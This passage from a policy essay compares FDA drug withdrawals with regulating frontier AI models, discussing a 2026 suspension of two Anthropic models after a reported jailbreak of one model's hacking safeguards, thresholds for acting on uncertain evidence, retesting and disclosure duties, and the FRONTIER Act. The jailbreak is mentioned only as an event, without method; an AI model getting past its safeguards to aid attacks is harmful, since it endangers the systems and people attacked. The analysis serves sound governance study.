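Anthropic already knew about the model's hacking ability and had built Fable 5's safeguards to contain it, so the Amazon report did not overturn any finding about the model's capabilities. The closest parallel would be a drug with a known, deadly side effect that the FDA allows on sale only because pharmacists must check a patient's blood test before dispensing it. If inspectors found that some pharmacists were skipping the check, the drug would have become more dangerous to sell, even though the inspectors had learned nothing new about the drug itself.

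The order resembled reclassification in its effect, because it put the models in a category of their own that required a license after they had been released. The official who spoke to Axios also said that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, which amounts to an unwritten capability threshold. But the two models left the category 18 days later with the same underlying abilities. A weakness in Fable 5's safeguards can't explain why the order covered both models, since Mythos 5 never relied on those safeguards. The earlier worries about who had access may explain it better.

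As an emergency measure, the order most resembles the 1977 suspension of phenformin under the imminent hazard power. Phenformin had already killed patients, but nobody had reported an attack using the Fable 5 jailbreak. A government can reasonably act before the first attack, since waiting for one could be disastrous, but outsiders then have less evidence to judge its decision.

The procedures also differed. Phenformin's manufacturer had a right to an expedited hearing, while Anthropic got only meetings with officials. Doctors had about three months to switch their patients, but Anthropic's customers lost both models within five hours of the letter. Most could switch to another model, but those using Mythos 5 to protect their systems lost what Anthropic considered the best tool available. The European Union had been offered access to Mythos only days earlier, according to Chatham House's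 *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

The suspension was short largely because Anthropic could retrain a classifier in two weeks. By contrast, nobody could remove phenformin's danger, so it never returned to the general market. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, by William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, warns that fixes like Anthropic's are never permanent, and Anthropic also expects people to find more jailbreaks.

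The sponsor often gains from delay in an ordinary drug withdrawal, but the suspension gave Anthropic strong reasons to settle. It was losing business every day and had recently filed to go public. It agreed to commitments well beyond fixing the weakness, and did so before any hearing officer or advisory committee had examined Amazon's report.

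## Which lessons carry over to AI

Drug regulation depends on conditions that took most of a century to develop, and AI meets only some of them. A lesson from the FDA's record may therefore not apply to AI, even if it holds for drugs.

### What drug regulation depends on

In Carpenter and Ezell's description, the FDA's system combines two powers. The regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step, such as selling it. Each power strengthens the other. Because the FDA can refuse an application, it can write detailed rules for trials and companies will follow them. Carpenter and Ezell then set out the conditions that make this system workable for drugs and ask whether frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) meets them.

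| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A product with clear boundaries | Every patient takes the same molecule | Developers and users can retrain a model or connect it to new tools |
| Companies the regulator can identify | Sponsors are known and have staff who deal with the FDA | The main developers are known, but many other companies modify and deploy their models |
| Reliable ways to measure risk | Researchers have decades of data on harms such as liver damage | Catastrophic risk has no well-established indicators |
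| Tests the regulator knows about | Sponsors must file before they test a drug in people | Developers can test in private |
| Development that is hard to hide | Insurers and doctors rarely deal in unapproved drugs | Computing providers can notice large training runs, but smaller modifications are easy to miss |
| Other institutions that help | Doctors, insurers and courts also restrain sponsors | Comparable professions and legal duties are at an early stage |

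They think the most serious problems are that regulators would struggle to enforce rigorous testing and that nobody has good indicators of catastrophic risk. For reclassification, it is just as serious that what counts as the same product is unclear. The FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same substance. If a tester finds that a model crosses a threshold when it has a particular hacking tool, the regulator must decide whether the finding also applies to the model without that tool, a retrained copy and the next version. It would be reasonable to apply it to any version that a user could easily turn into the one tested.

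AI models can also be dangerous before anyone sells them. A failed drug on a shelf is unlikely to hurt anyone, but thieves can steal an unreleased model's weights, and the developer may use the model heavily in its own work. ARI (2026) therefore argues that the federal government should be able to see which advanced models developers are using internally and how far they have automated their research.

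Carpenter and Ezell (2024) did not regard these obstacles as permanent. The 1906 drug law let the government inspect and remove products already on sale, but did not require drugs to be approved. Congress added review before marketing in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962, as pharmacology and statistics improved. Carpenter and Ezell admitted that learning gradually has a drawback for AI, since the worst harms could happen before the lessons are learned.

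The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) also finds that FDA methods don't suit general-purpose models well, because nobody can list all the possible harms in advance. It recommends those methods for particular applications and suggests that financial rules on systemic risk may be a better guide for the models themselves. But it makes a strong case for copying how the FDA produces information. Sponsors research how their drugs work because they can't sell them otherwise, and the agency's own analysis of their data sometimes contradicts their conclusions.

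The AI Now Institute adds that regulators can't weigh an AI system's risks without evidence of its benefits, which developers rarely have to supply. A regulator deciding what to do about a model above a capability threshold can't ignore those benefits.

### How strong the new evidence has to be

In one respect, AI regulators have an easier job than the FDA had with rofecoxib, because a single success that a second team can repeat proves that a model has an ability. But regulators care about what people will do with that ability, which is a statistical question, as rofecoxib's risk was. A model might write a working attack and still add nothing for criminals who already have good tools, as specialists argued about the Fable 5 jailbreak. To measure how much a model helps, researchers could give novices a harmless task that needs similar skills and let half of them use the model. If 10 percent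 succeed without the model and 20 percent with it, the study needs about 200 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 1 and 2 percent, it needs about 2,300 per group. Even then, volunteers who spend an afternoon on the task may be a poor guide to what a determined criminal could do.

A regulator that waited for such a study before doing anything would repeat the FDA's experience with rofecoxib, so it needs a rule for acting on incomplete evidence. Let p be the probability that the new finding is right and the model really is above the threshold. Let C be the cost of strict rules if the finding is wrong, and H the harm from lenient rules if it is right. The expected cost of reclassifying the model provisionally is (1 − p) × C, and the expected cost of leaving it alone is p × H. Reclassifying is therefore better when

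p × H > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + H)

Suppose strict rules would cost $10 million if they proved unnecessary (C), and lenient rules would cost $90 million if strict ones were needed (H). Since H is nine times C, the regulator should reclassify the model once the probability that strict rules are needed (p) exceeds 1/10. At 20 percent, strict rules have an expected cost of $8 million and lenient ones $18 million, so the regulator should reclassify. At 5 percent, the expected costs are $9.5 million and $4.5 million, so it should wait.

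By this rule, the FDA should demand 95 percent certainty that a drug is harmful before removing it, as Graham accused it of doing, only if removing a safe drug is 19 times as bad as leaving a harmful one on sale.

H and C cover only the period until better tests settle the question, and H includes only harm that the stricter rules would prevent. If criminals can do the same thing with other models, H is small even if the test result is alarming. C depends on the measure. It may be so low for extra monitoring that a 1 percent probability justifies it, while a shutdown for which C equals H needs a probability above 50 percent.

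A single positive test can be enough to reclassify a model provisionally. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are above the threshold, and a test correctly flags 80 percent of those 50 but also flags 10 percent of the other 950. It flags 40 dangerous models and 95 harmless ones, so a flagged model has about a 30 percent chance of being dangerous. That justifies provisional reclassification in the example above. If a second team runs an equally good test and gets a negative result, the probability falls to about 9 percent and the model can return to the lenient class, while a positive result raises it to 77 percent. These figures assume that the teams' errors are independent. If both teams use the same flawed scoring program, the second result adds very little evidence.

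H is often a guess, so anyone who imagines a big enough disaster can use the rule to justify any restriction. Carpenter and Ezell warn against this kind of reasoning, and they doubt that anyone can assign probabilities to some AI risks. For those risks, the rule gives a false impression of precision. But officials who don't use the rule still make assumptions about probability, cost and harm. If they have to publish their estimates, other people can at least challenge them.

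A regulator that acts when the probability is barely above 10 percent will raise a false alarm about nine times in ten, and developers and the public will soon stop trusting it. Measures based on such weak evidence should therefore be mild and expire automatically.

The burden of proof should shift between the developer and the regulator as a case proceeds. Before release, the developer controls the model and most of the testing, so it should have to show that it tested thoroughly enough, for instance by using more computing power until scores stopped rising. To reclassify the model provisionally, the regulator should need a credible, reproducible result, which is much less than proof. After that, a developer that wants to avoid the extra duties should have to show that the finding is wrong, because it has the best access to the model and its records. Courts divide the burden in a similar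 way when the FDA withdraws a drug for safety reasons. But if the government wants to stop people from using the model altogether, it should bear the burden again, because a mistake would do much more harm.

### Disputes that outlast the product

AI models don't stay current long enough for disputes as slow as those over drug withdrawals. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites one tracker's estimate that a leading developer's frontier releases have come a median of 49 days apart in 2026, compared with about 170 in 2023. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay replying to Hassett's comparison with FDA drugs, says that models often last only 10 to 15 months. The FDA took 914 days to decide on Makena after proposing withdrawal, which is about twice as long as 15 months. Even the seven months for Pepaxto would take up about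 half of a model's lifetime or more.

A drug's sponsor gains some extra months of sales by contesting a withdrawal. But a developer that contests a reclassification for a year may keep nearly all the profit the model will ever earn, so it could win the dispute simply by prolonging it.

The newest models usually deserve most of the testers' time, but regulators still have reason to examine old ones, because companies build them into products that they don't update. A successor can also usually do whatever its predecessor could, so if a reclassification case ends when the developer retires the model, the regulator has to start again with the next one. It would be better to place the successor in the stricter class by default, unless the developer shows that it lacks the ability in question.

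The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, has deadlines that suit this pace. The largest developers would have to hire licensed verification organizations to assess them at least every six months. If new information or newly discovered capabilities led an organization to conclude that an earlier favorable finding was "no longer valid", it would have seven days to tell the government and the developer. The developer would have seven days to respond, and the organization another seven to judge the response. The government would receive the response and the organization's judgment within 21 days after the developer got the report.

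The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing within 10 days and see all the information behind the order, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide and would bear the burden of proof. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. Unlike the FDA in a dispute over a drug, the government would lose its restriction if it did nothing, so it would have a reason to act quickly.

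Expiry dates carry their own risk, because interim duties may lapse before an understaffed agency finishes its review. Khan (2026) raises this problem in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* when discussing a plan OpenAI published in June. The plan would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models before release, but the center could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation was late. Khan points out that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as the center's capacity. The default should depend on what testers know at the deadline. If a routine review is unfinished, the developer can release the model, but if there is already a credible finding of danger, the interim duties should continue for one more fixed period.

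Those duties need not include a shutdown. The developer could watch more closely for misuse, check the identity of customers who want the risky function, or stop offering it to new customers, as Britain did for new avacopan patients. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order could apply only to certain users, purposes or means of access. The developer should also have to give testers access within days. A good retest may take only weeks, so a regulator can reasonably keep the interim period short.

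Withdrawing a model works only if the developer still controls it, because no order can recall published weights. The FRONTIER Act would extend an emergency order to modified versions of a model, but the order would mainly bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly work with them. An unrelated user who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

Under the decision rule, a much smaller chance of danger justifies holding a model back when the developer plans to publish its weights. Suppose a dangerous model does $9 million of harm a month, and withholding a harmless one costs the public $1 million a month. If the developer keeps the weights and testers need two months to determine whether the model is dangerous, the regulator should act once the probability of danger reaches 10 percent, as before. If the developer instead publishes the weights, suppose a dangerous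 model would do harm for two years before better models made it irrelevant. Postponing a harmless release by two months costs $2 million, while releasing a dangerous model does $216 million of harm, so two more months of testing are worthwhile even if the chance of danger is only 1 percent. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the extra tests would give a clear answer. But the example illustrates why a regulator should demand much more thorough testing, including attempts to retrain the model for harmful purposes, before a developer publishes weights than before it offers a model through its own servers.

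### What developers should disclose, and when they should retest

Merck was slow to give the FDA an unfavorable analysis of rofecoxib, and ChemoCentryx never disclosed one of avacopan. AI developers have even more opportunity to be selective, because they can run a test in private as often as they like. Suppose a model is above a threshold, but each test set-up has an independent 30 percent chance of placing it below. A developer that tries five set-ups and reports only the most reassuring result has an 83 percent chance of being able to report that the model is below the threshold. Developers should therefore register important tests before running them and report every result.

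The FRONTIER Act would partly address the problem of omitted results. Its transparency reports would have to include the results of every catastrophic-risk assessment a developer carried out under its published safety plan. It would also prohibit developers from knowingly giving a false impression about those results, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. That wording is better than the drug law's ban on "untrue" statements, which has let Amgen argue that an omission doesn't count as one.

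A duty to report bad news gives developers a reason not to look for it. A company that expects trouble might run fewer tests or use weaker prompts. The FDA deals with this by requiring trials, so that a sponsor can't protect its drug by not testing it. An AI regulator would also have to require a minimum testing effort, such as a computing budget and a number of attempts, and could reduce penalties for developers that promptly report problems they find themselves.

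Outside testers can also look for what the developer did not. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they often get limited access to models, little information and little time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Testers need the complete records of earlier runs as well as the scores, since a model may have failed only because a tool crashed or the tokens ran out.

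Developers have good reason not to publish such records, which may contain trade secrets or instructions for an attack, but reviewers can still read them under secure conditions. Khan criticizes OpenAI's plan because it lets a developer both write its own safety report and decide what to leave out, and recommends that the developer file a complete, confidential version with a regulator. A policy proposal published in June by Anthropic (2026) would give independent evaluators the company's unredacted risk reports and let them publish most of their criticisms, including whether they considered the redactions justified.

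An evaluator with full access may still be too lenient. Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer would choose its own licensed verification organization, so these organizations would have some reason to be lenient to win business. The government could revoke the license of an organization that approved inadequate safeguards, but perhaps only after something had gone wrong. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random in high-stakes cases. Random assignment would remove much of the incentive to be lenient, but it requires more good evaluators than now exist.

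AI Now Institute observes that the FDA has the most power just before a drug goes on sale, when the sponsor most wants something from it, and much less afterwards. The slow progress of avacopan's required safety study illustrates this. An AI regulator should therefore settle the date, budget and evaluator for the first retest before the model is released. It could also make the below-threshold finding expire if the retest doesn't take place. A developer that delayed would then lose its lenient status, whereas a drug sponsor with an unfinished confirmatory trial usually keeps its approval.

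Several schemes call for reviews every six months. At the current pace, a leading developer would release three or four models in that time, so specific events, instead of a fixed schedule, should trigger some retests. Better attack tools, a new training method or a large drop in the cost of computing could make an old result unreliable. The FRONTIER Act would let the government order an extra assessment at any time to check an earlier finding.

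These remedies may still be too weak in the United States, because AI developers, unlike drug sponsors, don't need the regulator's approval for their next product. AI Now Institute notes that large technology companies treat fines as an ordinary expense. The FRONTIER Act would fine a developer up to $1 million a day for each violation of its disclosure and verification duties. For one violation lasting a year, that is at most $365 million, less than 1 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue. Anthropic suggests fines that rise with a company's worldwide revenue and, as an option for lawmakers, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects a violation. The ban would probably matter more than any fine, because it would make developers depend on the regulator in the way that makes drug sponsors careful.

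### Slower technology and political abuse

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that the drug approval system kills people by delaying treatments. It cites beta blockers, heart drugs that American patients got years after Europeans did, and estimates that such delays cause thousands of deaths a year. Officials get blamed for approving a harmful drug, but hardly anyone notices the patients who died because a good drug was late. Delaying a general-purpose AI model could be worse because it might slow medicine, cybersecurity and research at once. The essay adds that big companies can afford lawyers and get through long waits, while startups and university laboratories can't.

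The argument about delay is strongest against a system that requires approval before every release. It applies much less to reclassification, which usually leaves the model in use. Most of the 10 to 15 years that the essay cites between a drug's discovery and its approval is spent on research and trials, not on the FDA's review, and AI tests usually take days or weeks. Still, the essay is right that officials tend to be too cautious when they are blamed only for harm, and a regulator that estimates H but never C would also be too cautious.

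Whether a law harms small companies depends on which companies it covers. The FRONTIER Act's verification duties would apply only to developers that had earned over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. Those thresholds would exempt startups, although Khan warns that such requirements can burden a growing company just as it reaches the top tier.

Critics also fear that politicians would use the power to approve models to punish companies they dislike. Londoño (2026) makes this argument in the Cato Institute's *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* and opposes an FDA for AI. But he thinks the administration's informal control of AI releases may be even worse, because the FDA at least has to give technical reasons and follow a known procedure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the voluntary testing program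 a licensing system in practice and said that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 supports this view. The administration cleared the model on July 8 for release beyond its limited preview, according to an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress.

Both criticisms support writing down the rules. Under Anthropic's proposal, an agency could act only on specific violations, would have to treat equally capable models alike, and might need a court's approval for any remedy. In an emergency it could act first, but its order would be reversed after a set period unless a court upheld it. These limits would make political retaliation harder, but they would also prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk. If its testers found a danger that both the developer and the independent evaluator had missed, it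 might have to wait for one of them to agree, unless the government was itself serving as the evaluator. Anthropic would also be subject to these rules, so the limits it suggests should be examined carefully.

The FRONTIER Act gives the government more freedom. The commerce secretary, a political appointee, would make the final decision on emergency orders and could overrule the department's own AI security chief. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. But the secretary would have to publish final orders with reasons, and the government could not use any other law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would seem to rule out a repeat of the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but officials could still give a different reason, such as the foreign military intelligence risk Lutnick cited then.

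Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the courts would probably allow an approval system for AI models, even though critics argue that requiring approval for software that produces text would violate the First Amendment, which generally prevents the government from censoring speech in advance. They also think the Constitution protects a model's algorithms more than its weights, though the law is unsettled. They are more concerned about administrative law, because an agency would need new legislation from Congress before it could require approvals, and the usual process for writing regulations may be too slow for AI. Congress could therefore set the deadlines, the burden of proof and the right to a hearing in the statute, and leave the agency to update the tests.

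LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows the bill still before House committees. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the government could raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it. Even if Congress passes the bill, the government could not use it to bring a smaller model under the stricter rules if new tests showed that the model was dangerous.
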